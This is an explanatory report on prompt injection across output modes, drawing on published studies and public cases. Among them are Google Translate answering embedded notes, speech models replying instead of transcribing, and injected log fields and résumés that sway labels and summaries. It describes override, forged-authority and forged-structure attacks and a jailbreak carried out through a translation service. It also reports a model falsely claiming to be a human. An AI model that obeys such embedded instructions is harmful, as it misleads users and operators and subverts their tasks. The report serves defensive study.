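# Why the same model follows embedded instructions in some output modes and not in others

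## What it means for a model to be injectable in one mode

Prompt injection is a failure in which an AI model obeys an embedded instruction, meaning a command that appears in the material the model is processing and that neither its user nor its operator gave. The material may be a web page, an email, a recording or a photograph, and the model may produce text, speech, images or video. The same model can obey an embedded instruction in one kind of job and ignore it in another.

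A model is injectable in one output mode if instructions embedded in its input can make it follow them when it produces that kind of output. Suppose a village library's French notice about its new opening hours includes a sentence asking the reader to write a short poem about the sea, and someone gives the notice to a language model for three separate tasks. Asked to translate it into English, the model should translate the whole notice, including the request for a poem. Asked to label it as "notice", "event" or "advertisement", the model should answer with one word. Asked for a two-sentence summary, it should report the new hours and may mention the request or leave it out. None of the three answers should contain a poem. If the model writes a poem instead of the translation but gets the label and summary right, it is injectable in its translation mode, at least by this notice, and nobody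 has yet seen it fail in the other two.

An output mode is a way of running a model that fixes what kind of output it gives, such as a translation, a label, an image or a tool call (a request to another program). The configuration is broader and covers everything people set for a single run around the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training): the system prompt with the operator's standing instructions, the task, the output format, the sampling and guidance settings, whether the model reasons in writing first, and which tools it has.

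*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes an application that joins an instruction q to some data x and returns f(q ⊕ x), where f is the model and ⊕ joins two strings in order. The instruction q describes the target task, which is what the user wants done. An attacker changes x into x′, which contains an instruction for some other task, and the attack succeeds if f(q ⊕ x′) accomplishes that injected task instead of the target task. The paper's examples of target tasks include translation, summarising and spam detection. In the library notice example, f and x′ stay the same all three times and only q changes.

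### Why material can act as an instruction

The problem begins with the ⊕ in that formula. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares language models with databases, which once had a similar weakness. Database engineers fixed it with parameterised queries, which prevent a visitor's input from running as a command. Developers can't build the same barrier into a language model, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". The model predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. He concludes that developers may never fully remove prompt injection and should plan for what remains.

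Chat models add some structure to this. A program called the chat template turns the messages of a conversation into a single flat sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model works with), with markers for who is speaking (see the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). The usual roles are system, user, assistant and tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that each marker is meant to tell the model how to treat the text, so a tool tag, for instance, means outside content that the model should use but never obey. Only training gives the tags this meaning. Their form is arbitrary, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) notes that different model families mark the same role with entirely different token sequences.

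In principle, a model could tell who sent a passage from the tags alone. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, point out that modern templates separate messages with special tokens that can never occur inside a message. A model need only look back to the last special token and read the role written after it, which a two-layer transformer could do. But ordinary training does not force a model to learn this rule. Short requests nearly always come from users and blocks of structured data nearly always come from tools, so a model that goes by style gets the role right almost as reliably as one that goes by the tag. The two rules give different answers only on unusual input, such as a web page containing a sentence that reads like a user's request. Ye and colleagues call the resulting mix-up role confusion.

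Some jobs don't have even the tag. When a person pastes the library notice into a chat window and types "translate this" above it, the whole message has only one role, and no special token marks where the request ends and the notice begins. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarises several vendors' rules on which text outranks which, and they rank text quoted inside a user's message lowest, along with web pages and tool outputs. To apply that rule here, the model has to work out from the wording alone which part of the message is quoted.

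An ordinary model starts with the same numerical vector for a token whether the token belongs to an instruction or to data. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes an architecture that rotates the vectors of data tokens, so that instructions and data are represented differently from the first layer onward.

### Jailbreaks, and reading without obeying

Injection and jailbreaking overlap and are often discussed together. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal, which is to get content that the model's safety training taught it to refuse. They define injection by its method, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or a user. Making a translation tool write code is an injection that breaks only the application's rules. A forbidden request typed into a model with no system prompt can be a jailbreak but not an injection, because there is no instruction to override.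 The poem in the library notice would not trigger a safety filter. A model's record against jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence about its record against injection, and vice versa. This matters because some of the cleanest measurements of how configuration changes a model's behaviour come from jailbreak studies.

The definition also depends on what the model was asked to do with the data. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) tested a defence that marks data as data, and found that the attacks that still succeeded were all cases where the developer had told the model to use the data as instructions, for example to follow the steps in a document. A model that follows those steps is doing what its operator asked, so it would be odd to call that an injection.

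A model can read an embedded instruction without obeying it. A faithful translator, for example, has to read the line about the poem closely to translate it. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, therefore count an attack as successful only if the response visibly and materially carries out the embedded instruction. Quoting, describing, translating, refusing or warning about the instruction does not count. They also distinguish between the input containing an injected instruction, the model registering it, and the model acting on it.

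Registering an injected instruction does not reliably stop a model from following it. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of eight open-weight models, taken before the model wrote its first word. On kinds of attack and task absent from the training data, the classifiers detected whether the latest tool result held an injected instruction with an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.98 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The models still often carried out the instruction. The researchers examined 634 turns in which the classifier for one model, Qwen3-8B, had correctly detected an injection. According to Gupta and Tembey, in 47.0% of these turns the model wrote in its reasoning that there was a risk and still took no defensive action. Qwen3-8B is a small model, and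 on the hardest tests it was the most easily hijacked of the six that Dong and colleagues compared, so the 47% should not be assumed to hold for stronger systems. The result does show that a remark like "this looks suspicious" is not proof that a model resisted.

### Attack success rate and the configuration

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts or test scenarios in which the embedded instruction or attack succeeds. Reports tend to give one ASR per model, as if it were a fixed property. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) instead treat it as an estimate of an underlying probability that depends on the system prompt, the temperature, the method of choosing tokens and the other settings of the run.

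In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) write attack success rate as ASR(m, a, s), where m is the model, a is the attack, and s is the state that earlier text has put the model in. Earlier jailbreak studies in effect wrote ASR(m, a). The third term is needed because one fixed jailbreak attack on Llama-2-7B succeeded 2% of the time with no special system prompt and 58% of the time with an ordinary one unrelated to safety. Their s excludes sampling settings, but this report uses s for the whole configuration, which is more useful. A model is injectable in one mode and not in another when, for the same m and a, ASR(m, a, s₁) is well above ASR(m, a, s₂) and the latter is low.

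A gap between two such numbers can also come from the scoring. A person, or more often another model, judges each response and can make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems, the expected measured rates are 60% and 46%. The same thing could happen between two modes of one model, since it is easier to notice a poem in place of a one-word label than to decide whether a summary is slanted to suit an embedded request. *Semantic Overlays* includes a simple check for part of this problem. Its testers ran every item again without an injection to see whether it would still be scored as a success.

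The number of tries matters as well. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.01 and k = 392, the chance of at least one success is 0.98, so an attack that fails 99 times in 100 looks almost certain to succeed if the tester counts only the best of 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues chose those figures because a well-known jailbreak study had compared the best of 392 sampled answers from its own method with a single answer from a rival method.

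However, using an average ASR as p makes the formula overestimate the success rate over repeated attempts. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested whether an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be made to carry out five malicious tasks. The average success rate was 57% for one attempt and 80% for 25 attempts. If p were 0.57 in every scenario, the formula would give more than 99% after only six attempts. The average reached only 80% because some attacks almost never work, however often they are repeated, while a few that nearly always work raised the single-attempt average.

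Answers vary between attempts because a model computes a score z for every possible next token and then draws one at random. Temperature, T, controls the draw. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SecInfer*, give the standard formula:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

A high temperature T flattens the probabilities and a low T sharpens them, while greedy decoding always picks the most likely token instead of sampling. Suppose the response to the library notice can start with only two words, one that begins the translation and one that begins the poem, and the translation's word scores 2 points higher. When sampling, the model then starts the poem 12% of the time at T = 1, 27% at T = 2 and under 2% at T = 0.5. Under greedy decoding it never starts the poem unless the embedded instruction has made the poem's word score higher, in which case it always does.

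Image and video generators also have a setting called the guidance scale, a number that controls how strongly the prompt or reference image steers the output.

### Three meanings of "the same model in another mode"

Users say "the same model in another mode" about at least three different situations, and an ASR comparison supports different conclusions in each.

Sometimes the weights and input text are identical and only the sampling settings differ, such as the temperature, the guidance scale or the number of answers drawn. Any difference in ASR beyond chance and judging error then comes from how the system turned the model's scores into output.

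In other cases the weights are identical but the text around the material differs, because it sets another task, gives the model another persona in the system prompt, or uses another chat template. The translation, label and summary of the library notice belong here if one set of weights produced all three. Some switches that look like a change of model also belong here, because they change only a few tokens of text. Alibaba's Qwen3 has a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a non-thinking mode. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers trained one model on both kinds of example, and a flag in the prompt selects the mode. A developer can also prevent the reasoning by having the template insert an empty reasoning block at the start of the model's turn. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) confirms that both modes are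 in the same model and that an argument of the chat template switches between them.

In the remaining case, one product name covers different weights or different pipelines. A company may send quick questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model, put a separate speech recogniser in front of its voice service, or run a filter in the browser version but not in the API. It may also use a compressed copy of the model, with weights rounded to save memory, in some modes. The user sees one name and a menu of modes, and often cannot tell from outside what changes between them.

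A comparison can show that the configuration made the difference only if both modes use the same weights and only the sampling settings, or only the prompt and template, change. This report therefore identifies the type of comparison in each later case. The type is easy to determine for open-weight models, because the experimenter loads the weights file. For commercial products, whether it can be determined depends on what the company has disclosed. If the company has disclosed nothing, a difference between two modes may come from their using different models.

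## Translation and transcription services that answer instead of converting

In the library notice example, a correct English translation still contains a sentence asking the reader for a poem, while a model that only has to label the notice doesn't have to repeat the request. Whenever a service converts words from one form to another, an instruction in the source should remain an instruction in the output. An operator therefore can't protect a translation model by training it to drop commands or by blocking outputs that contain them, because either measure would spoil correct translations. To choose the right words in another language, the model also has to work out what the writer is asking for, of whom, and how politely, which gives it most of what it needs to comply.

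Conversion services also often receive instructions when there is no attacker. People dictate questions, translate emails full of requests, and record meetings in which colleagues assign each other tasks. A service that answers even a small share of these instead of converting them fails in normal use.

### Google Translate in February 2026

The best-known case began when the Tumblr user Argumate posted screenshots from Google Translate. Argumate had typed a question in Chinese and, on the line below it, a note in English asking for an answer. Google Translate translated the question into English, then printed an answer where the note should have appeared. When Argumate asked whether it thought it was conscious, it printed "(Yes)".

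A writer on the forum LessWrong repeated the tests on 7 February 2026 and described them in *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026). The tester used Firefox on Windows, logged into a Google account, with a VPN set to Chicago. All of Argumate's examples worked again except a request for an opinion about Google's founders, which Google Translate refused. It answered the question about consciousness roughly half the time, though the post gives no count of attempts.

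| What the tester varied | The service answered | The service did not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic or French into English | English into other languages |
| Language of the note | English | French, German or Japanese |
| Position of the note | On its own line | On the same line as the question |
| Wording of the note | Argumate's original phrase | Reworded versions |
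| Marks around the note | Parentheses, brackets or none | |

The subject of the question made little difference. Sums, capital cities and philosophical questions all drew answers.

The tester was puzzled that the reworded notes failed, and suggested that the original phrase might resemble the instructions Google used in training. Other people's results count against this explanation. One commenter asked for a sentence to be rewritten in 65 words, instead of asking for an answer, and got a 48-word story. *Google Translate PWNED*, a blog post by the security trainer Haines, describes notes with quite different wording. Some phrases probably work better than others, but no single phrase was required.

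In every case in the table where the service answered instead of translating, it was translating into English and the note was already in English, so a faithful translation would have copied the note unchanged. The model may not treat text already in the target language as text to translate, or it may follow instructions in English more readily than those in other languages. A tester could distinguish between these explanations by having the service translate Chinese into French with a note in French, but the post reports no such test.

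Many readers could not reproduce the result. One succeeded only after setting the source language to auto-detect, which the original tester did not remember needing. Another reader failed on 10 February with both auto-detect and a chosen language. Chrome on an Android phone gave an ordinary translation. One commenter got "(Yes)" from Firefox on a desktop computer, but got a translation of the note when the browser identified itself as a phone.

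Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (9 February 2026) offered a simpler rule: the answers appeared only in the service's newer Advanced mode, and switching to Classic mode stopped them. Android Central's *Google Translate’s latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot* gave the same account and added that the fault mostly affected languages such as Chinese and Japanese. Neither article describes a systematic test. Haines provides a little independent support, because the Advanced option did not appear on Haines's screen and the service translated a Japanese request normally, ignoring the note beneath it.

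Google had not commented publicly when the two outlets wrote. The LessWrong tester considered reporting the fault but did not, because Google excludes prompt injection from its reward programme for AI bugs. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* says one reason for excluding jailbreaks is that they typically affect only the user's own session. That fits what happened in Translate, where the same person typed the note and read the answer. It would fit less well if the note were in a web page that a stranger was translating. The tester thought this was the more serious danger but did not try website translation, document translation or the API.

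Gavish (April 2026) wrote for Google's AI security team, in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you “solve” and move on." He was writing about Google's office software, not Translate. It is unclear whether Google has fixed Translate. By 10 February some users could not get it to answer, but they may have been using a different system from the start.

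The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* reports that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, used the same injection technique as a jailbreak to obtain instructions for making drugs and malware. These reports don't show whether the model refuses less often as a translator than as a chatbot, because they consist of screenshots and include no comparison with the same model in a chat window.

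### One model with a weak boundary, or two models

The LessWrong post concludes that training a model for one task does not give it a robust boundary between content to process and instructions to follow. Another explanation is that Advanced and Classic run different models, only one of which can follow instructions. Both explanations are probably true. A weak boundary would explain why Advanced answers at all, while a difference in models would explain why Classic does not.

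The first evidence for two models is the app's own menu. In November 2025, Li's *Google Translate adding model picker for ‘Advanced’ or ‘Fast’ translations* reported a new panel in the iPhone app headed "Choose text translation model", with Advanced as the default and Fast as the alternative. (The February reports call the alternative Classic.) Engadget's *Google Translate now offers Gemini-assisted translations* reported that the app described Advanced as "using Gemini", Google's family of language models. Engadget tested both modes on a line from Molière in which a character says that a poem belongs in the toilet. Fast produced "he's fit for the closet", while Advanced conveyed the joke. On 12 December, Yao's *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate* (2025) announced Gemini-based text translation for the United States and India, between English and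 nearly 20 languages, in the app and on the web. A staged release like this would explain some of the failed replications.

Google also sells translation to developers, and there it is more open about the models. Google Cloud's *Translate text* lists two. The Translation LLM is a language model "powered by Gemini" that Google fine-tuned for translation. The other is a neural machine translation (NMT) model, the older kind of system, which learns from pairs of sentences with the same meaning in two languages. Nothing in that training rewards a system for answering a question, so to an NMT model a note asking for an answer is one more sentence to convert. Google advertises the NMT model for its speed, with translations in about a tenth of a second, and the Translation LLM for its quality. This matches the two options in the consumer app very well. But Google Cloud's page does not say which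 models the app uses, so the match remains an inference. (Android Central calls the older mode a statistical system, which does not fit Google's description of its NMT model.)

Less is known about which Gemini model is behind Advanced. The Decoder notes that Google has not named it and that the service's own claim to be Gemini 1.5 Pro is unreliable. The service also falsely told one LessWrong commenter that it was a teacher, had a family and a regular job, and spoke no French. When asked about its hair, it produced a sentence with a blank where the colour should go. Commenters also guessed at the model from the year it gave as the current one, and came up with several candidates. These answers show only that some language model able to follow instructions was handling the text.

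They also undermine the post's more striking claim, that the injection exposes an underlying model that by default believes it is conscious. One commenter suggested that the model was making up sample answers, which fits the blank hair colour much better than self-report does.

The tests show a weak boundary, in that some content acted as a command. They do not show that task-specific training was to blame, because nobody outside Google knows what training or prompting kept Advanced on its task. If Advanced is the Translation LLM, Google fine-tuned it. Haines supposes instead that Advanced is a general Gemini model given a simple instruction to translate. The two would be hard to tell apart from outside. Whatever Google did seems to have worked for many inputs, since the service treated notes in French, German and Japanese as ordinary text.

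The difference between Advanced and Classic is therefore almost certainly a difference between models or pipelines, and it can't show how changing the configuration affects one fixed model. The variation inside Advanced looks more promising for that purpose because the tester changed only the text, but Google may still have sent different requests to different systems. The commenter who switched between a desktop and a phone identity found strong evidence of such routing, since the label a browser sends about itself should not affect how a model reads Chinese. The 50% success rate on the consciousness question could also reflect either one model choosing at random between two almost equally likely continuations, or two systems sharing the traffic, with one always answering and the other never answering.

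### What controlled studies of translation add

Researchers had measured the weakness before Google's upgrade. In *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection* (2024), Sun and Miceli-Barone embedded English instructions in translation tasks across several language pairs and tested several families of language models at different sizes. Under some conditions, the larger models were easier to hijack than the smaller ones, although larger models usually do better on a task. The researchers trace the weakness to the generality of language models. A user sets the task in ordinary words, so ordinary words in the input can set a different one. The models tested are now old, so the result is weak evidence of how often a current one would fail, but it does count against assuming that a better translator is safer.

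*SpeechMapper* (Mohapatra, Zanon Boito and Calapodescu, 2026) provides more recent evidence on how training ties a model to a conversion task. The researchers attached a speech encoder to a language model through a projector, a smaller network that turns sound into vectors the language model can read as if they were words. They trained the projector only on transcription, then asked the combined system to translate English speech into other languages, with no embedded instructions anywhere.

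The last stage of training minimised a weighted sum of two errors:

L = (1 − σ) · L_CE + σ · L_MSE.

L_CE measures how far the language model's output is from the correct transcript, and L_MSE measures how far the projector's vectors are from those of the written words. With σ = 0, only L_CE counts, and the version built on Llama 3.1 8B replied in the requested language 56.6% of the time and in English 31.5% of the time. This suggests that it often transcribed when it should have translated. With σ = 0.9, it replied in the requested language 87% of the time and in English 2.3% of the time. The version built on EuroLLM 9B changed less, and its English replies fell from 6.6% to 3.3%.

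Mohapatra and colleagues kept the language model's weights frozen throughout, so the difference came from the projector. This is the reverse of the Google Translate failure, because the system ignored a genuine instruction and continued with the task it was trained on. That is a defect in a general assistant but might be useful in a dictation service, since a system that fails to translate on request might also transcribe a question in a recording instead of answering it. The study did not test this, but it does show that training can greatly strengthen or weaken a system's tendency to stick to one task without changing the language model itself.

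### Speech recognisers that reply

A complaint about dictation closely resembles the Google Translate case. *Gemini 2.5 Flash Transcriptions*, a post by Quinn_Damerell on Google's developer forum, describes using the real-time version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to transcribe speech. It worked about 95% of the time, but in the other 5% the model replied to the speaker. When someone asked "What model are you?", it usually wrote that it was Google Gemini.

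The developer had told the model in the system prompt to return only the words spoken, ignore every instruction in the audio, and never chat or explain. The prompt also included that same question as an example, with the correct transcript. This is a harder test than the Translate case because the operator's instruction is known and very clear. However, the evidence is one user's report with an estimated percentage, and a person who replied on the forum could not reproduce the fault.

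If each utterance had an independent 5% chance of failing, a conversation of 20 utterances would have a 64% chance of containing at least one reply in place of a transcript. In practice, the failures probably cluster on questions and requests, so an average rate might overstate the problem for lectures and understate it for interviews.

As an alternative, the developer turned on the same service's separate transcription of the incoming audio, which never answered the speaker but was noticeably less accurate. Google Translate users face a similar choice between a capable mode that sometimes replies and a simpler one that doesn't. It is unclear from the forum thread whether the separate transcription comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash or a dedicated speech recogniser, so it can't be used to compare two output modes of the same model.

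Studies have measured injection through speech, but on tasks other than translation and transcription. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, Hou, He and colleagues (2025) tested five models that accept audio, including GPT-4o-audio-preview, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-multimodal. In one attack, the user asked a written question about a recording, and the attacker added a spoken instruction to answer a different question. The share of failed attacks differed by more than 90 percentage points between the best and worst models.

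No model did well on every test. GPT-4o-audio-preview was among the worst at resisting spoken commands, but it was nearly perfect at resisting added audio that contained biased remarks instead of a command. Phi-4-multimodal resisted commands well, but when attackers tried to sway its judgements of recordings, its robustness score differed more than eightfold between rating emotion and rating sound quality. The model's weights were the same for both tasks, but the recordings and injected audio differed, so the task alone may not account for the gap.

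Hou and colleagues also found that models that scored higher on an instruction-following test tended to resist spoken commands less. They tested only five models, too few to establish a correlation, but they then fine-tuned open models to follow instructions better and report that the results fit the trend. The trend is also consistent with Sun and Miceli-Barone's finding about model size. Together, these findings suggest that the abilities that make a general model a more accurate transcriber also make it more likely to act on what the speaker says, which would explain the trade-off the Gemini developer met. Nobody has yet tested this directly by asking one model to transcribe the same questions and commands under several prompts and having a judge count the replies.

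### Words that were never spoken

A speech model can also mistakenly insert words from its prompt into a transcript. Companies often give the model background text, such as an agenda or a list of names, so that it spells unusual words correctly. Züfle and Niehues (2026), in *When Helpful Context Leaks*, asked whether a word from that text can replace a similar-sounding word in the recording. In their example, a speaker says "Texas" and the model writes "Nexus", the name of a confidential project mentioned in the prompt. Anyone who reads the transcript then learns that the project exists.

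The researchers built 679 pairs of similar-sounding words from three collections of English speech. For each pair, the recording contained one word and the prompt contained the other. They tested two open models, Qwen2.5 Omni 7B and Phi-4 Multimodal, and counted how often the transcript contained the word from the prompt instead of the spoken one. Background text at first made the models worse at transcription in general, so the researchers also fine-tuned both models on 1,128 recordings with helpful context.

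After this fine-tuning, the models leaked nothing when the prompt had no background text. They leaked when the background text was the single word, and leaked more when the word was in a plausible sentence. Adding up to nine more sentences made little further difference. The weights and recordings were the same in these comparisons, so the text in the prompt caused the change. Leakage fell sharply when the prompt also contained the word actually spoken.

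Züfle and Niehues then taught the models the special vocabulary by fine-tuning them on recordings of the words. With no background text in the prompt, this gave high accuracy and almost no leakage. Combining such training with a misleading prompt gave more leakage than the prompt alone.

In these models, the prompt and the sound both influence each word of the output, and a strong enough hint from one can override the other. This is not prompt injection, because the background text contains no command and the operator put it there on purpose. But it is relevant because it shows that the recording alone does not determine the transcript, and that the prompt does more than set the task.

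### Scripts that direct the voice

Text-to-speech models also sometimes answer a question they were told to read aloud. *New audio models from OpenAI* (Willison, 2025) quotes Jeff Harris of OpenAI on the company's earlier model, gpt-4o-audio-preview, which would often say "Rome" when a developer told it to speak a question about the capital of Italy. OpenAI gave the model's successor, gpt-4o-mini-tts, extra training on reading scripts exactly as written. Harris said that answers were "still possible, but should be quite rare", though he gave no rates. His account suggests that extra training on a conversion task reduces this failure without eliminating it.

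For the newer model, OpenAI's demonstration page let users put stage directions in the script, in parentheses. When Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, included a direction to whisper the next passage, the model sometimes whispered and sometimes said the word "whisper" aloud, leaving out the rest of the direction. The risk of injection arises when somebody other than the user wrote the script, as with a news article or an email, because a remark in parentheses can change how the model reads it. Willison concluded that nobody could safely use the feature on arbitrary text.

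He also thought that the results might vary with the voice. OpenAI offered 11 base voices for this model, so a difference between them would be a good example of a style setting changing whether a model follows embedded instructions. For now this is only a suspicion from informal use, and chance alone could easily create the impression. Suppose every voice performs a stage direction exactly half the time, and a tester has each of the 11 read the script ten times. There is about a 46% chance that at least one voice will perform the direction eight or more times, which would make it look unusually likely to follow instructions. A proper test would need many more readings of the same script in each voice, and a second round to check whether the voices that stood out still did.

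## Summaries, labels and fixed formats: one document, several tasks

Text tasks allow a cleaner comparison than voices or translation modes, because a tester can give one model the same document several times and change only the task. Security logs, which record the traffic a computer system receives, suit this kind of test because an intruder writes part of each record. The requested web address, the browser's name and the username in a failed login all come from the sender, so any of them can contain an embedded instruction to the language model that later reads the log.

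### One model, three jobs

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, label artificial log entries, summarise them in free text or recommend a response, all at temperature 0. For each task they generated 200 entries, 120 of which recorded attacks such as attempts to break into a database. In one field of each attack entry, they embedded an instruction intended to make the model treat the attack as harmless.

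They tried four kinds of injection:

- A direct override orders the model to disregard its instructions.
- Forged authority attributes a harmless verdict to someone senior in the security team.
- Forged structure imitates the marker that ends a log entry and adds a false verdict, as if the analysis were already complete.
- A disguised instruction is made to look like encoded data.

They also compared three defences with a naive version, which pastes the fields into the prompt without protection. The structured version puts each field inside tags and warns the model that the contents are untrusted. The sanitised version adds a filter that removes suspicious phrases from the log. The constrained version keeps the tags and the warning but replaces the filter with a fixed answer format, such as one of three labels or one of a few prewritten sentences.

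Pandey and Bhujang scored the results in two ways. The suppression rate counts only outputs that explicitly label an attack "benign". The injection success rate for summaries also counts those that accept the embedded instruction, leave out the attack or play it down. For the labelling task the two measures are the same. These are the results for forged structure:

| Defence | Attacks labelled benign | Summaries with an explicit benign label | Summaries the injection influenced |
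|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 17% | 0% | 96% |
| Structured | 17% | 0% | 75% |
| Sanitised | 22% | 0% | 27% |
| Constrained | 16% | 0% | 38% |

With the naive defence, the injection influenced about 115 of the 120 summaries. A tester who checked only for the false label would still score the model as perfectly safe when it summarises, and safer than when it labels.

One influenced summary described an obvious database attack as routine traffic and stated that the entry "has been classified as benign". Oddly, the suppression rate is still zero, perhaps because the check covered only separate verdicts and not the word "benign" in running text. A better check would detect that summary, but it would still miss one that left the attack out.

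Results for the other injections suggest that the model wasn't leaving out attacks by default. With the same task and the naive defence, disguised instructions influenced none of the summaries and direct overrides influenced 7%.

Summaries were not always the weaker mode, however. With the naive defence, forged authority changed 68% of labels and influenced 49% of summaries. With the structured defence the order reversed, to 15% of labels and 44% of summaries. Summarising was the most vulnerable task on average across the four kinds of injection, but someone who tested only forged authority on an undefended model would have concluded that labelling was. (The margins of error on the main rates are about 7 to 9 percentage points, too small to explain these gaps.)

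Recommendations were less vulnerable than summaries on average, but under the naive defence, forged structure still led the model to advise doing nothing about 39% of real attacks.

As far as an outside customer of OpenAI can tell, the weights were the same throughout, so the task and the surrounding text made the difference. The rates may not apply to other models. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) tested whether text inserted into a prompt could make four models abandon their task and print a marker. The inserted text worked 68% of the time on GPT-4o mini, 96% on GPT-4.1 mini and never on Claude Haiku 4.5.

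A security-related task does not seem to make the model safer either. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents, found that security-oriented tasks were not systematically safer than others. Attacks succeeded 49% of the time on one security-oriented task and 37% on another.

Newer models can still be much easier to influence in what they write than in what they do. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested web-browsing agents against attackers who could revise each injection up to 64 times. Attackers succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in 41% of cases when they tried only to change its answer, and in 8% when they tried to make it change something in an application. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81% and 29%.

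### Paired tasks in 2023

Pandey and Bhujang also wrote a simple simulator of the model, tuned to earlier published results from a time when crude overrides worked well. It predicted that direct overrides would change 92% of labels under the naive defence, but the real model never followed one.

Liu and colleagues' 2023 benchmark defined target and injected tasks. They used the same seven tasks in both roles, making 49 combinations, and tested these on ten models. Five of the tasks ask for a label, such as "spam" or "non-spam", and the other two are summarising and correcting grammar. Their strongest attack combined an override with a false statement that the target task was complete. They scored it partly by a matching rate, which compares the model's response with the one it gives when asked directly to do the injected task. A rate of 1 means that the two always match.

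Without defences, GPT-4's matching rate was between 0.85 and 0.88 for every target task, so a narrow task gave no protection. The tasks differed only when defences were added. A warning to ignore instructions in the data reduced the rate to 0.18 for hate-speech detection and 0.34 for spam detection, but left it at 0.85 for summaries. Putting separators around the data or repeating the task after it also did little to reduce the rate for summaries, but paraphrasing the data first reduced it to 0.20. All four defences made GPT-4's summaries of clean text considerably worse.

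The security logs showed a similar pattern three years later. Tags and a warning reduced the success rate of forged authority from 68% to 15% on labels, but only from 49% to 44% on summaries. One possible reason is that a summary is supposed to report a document's contents, and a warning not to obey a forged verdict isn't an instruction to leave it out. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the 2023 benchmark the model usually did an unrelated task instead of summarizing.

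The 2023 attack has become much less effective. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as agents on 87 long tasks, with instructions embedded in the data their tools returned. A close variant of the old combined attack succeeded about 1% of the time against GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Other ways of presenting an injected task succeeded against GPT-5 between 33% and 59% of the time. A model that passes a test based on old override attacks may therefore still be easy to hijack, whatever its output mode.

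### Scoring résumés in a fixed format

Job applicants have started to hide instructions to AI systems in their résumés, usually in tiny white text. At the job site Indeed, Akdemir and Levy tested how well such instructions work on a system that compares a résumé with an employer's criteria (*Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, 2025). The system gives each criterion a label from 0 (no evidence) to 4.

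The 1,200 experiments covered every combination of ten embedded instructions, five OpenAI models, 12 ways of prompting and two response formats. Each experiment used the same 50 job-applicant pairs, with 485 criteria in total. An injection succeeded if it reduced the number of 0 labels by a statistically significant amount. The success rate is therefore the share of experiments with a detectable effect, not the share of résumés with inflated scores, so it isn't comparable with the rates for the logs.

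Both response formats used an OpenAI API feature that guarantees an answer in a given JSON layout (a text format that stores data in named fields). One format also had a true-or-false field in which the model had to state whether the résumé contained an injection attempt. Injections succeeded in 182 of 600 experiments without this field and in 135 of 600 with it.

The benefit depended on the résumé's position in the prompt. When the résumé was in a user or tool message, the extra field reduced successes from 141 to 90 out of 450. When it was in the system message, where the operator's own instructions go, successes rose from 41 to 45 out of 150. Perhaps a model that has to look for an injection is better at resisting it, but only if the prompt doesn't present the résumé as part of the model's instructions. Akdemir and Levy did not test this explanation.

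The prompt made an even larger difference. GPT-4.1 mini followed all ten embedded instructions in its worst configuration and none in its best. The most effective prompt put the résumé inside tags in a user message, with warnings before and after it that the applicant was trying to manipulate the evaluation. With this prompt, only 2 of 50 injections across the five models succeeded in either format. The study did not measure how the prompt affected the accuracy of the labels, so it is unclear whether honest applicants would get fair scores.

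As with the log labels, a false claim of authority worked better than a simple override command. A claim that the chief executive had personally vetted the applicant succeeded in 56 of 120 experiments, compared with 20 of 120 for the override command.

### What a narrow output prevents

If the library's software accepts only "notice", "event" or "advertisement" as a label, no embedded sentence can make it output a poem. The restriction also limits leaks, because a choice among k options conveys at most log₂ k bits. One three-way label can therefore reveal at most about 1.6 bits of a secret in the prompt, whereas a free-text answer could include a whole password. But an instruction in the notice could still lead the model to choose "advertisement", and the software would accept that label.

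In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested a defence that checks whether a response is a valid answer to the target task. It missed every attack on the two tasks with free-text answers, but only 15% to 17% of attacks on the five label tasks. On label tasks, the check works when the injected task differs from the target task, because an answer such as "positive" is not valid for a spam filter. It fails when the two tasks are the same, because the attacker then wants one of the permitted answers. One in seven injected tasks (14%) matched the target task, which would account for nearly all the misses on label tasks.

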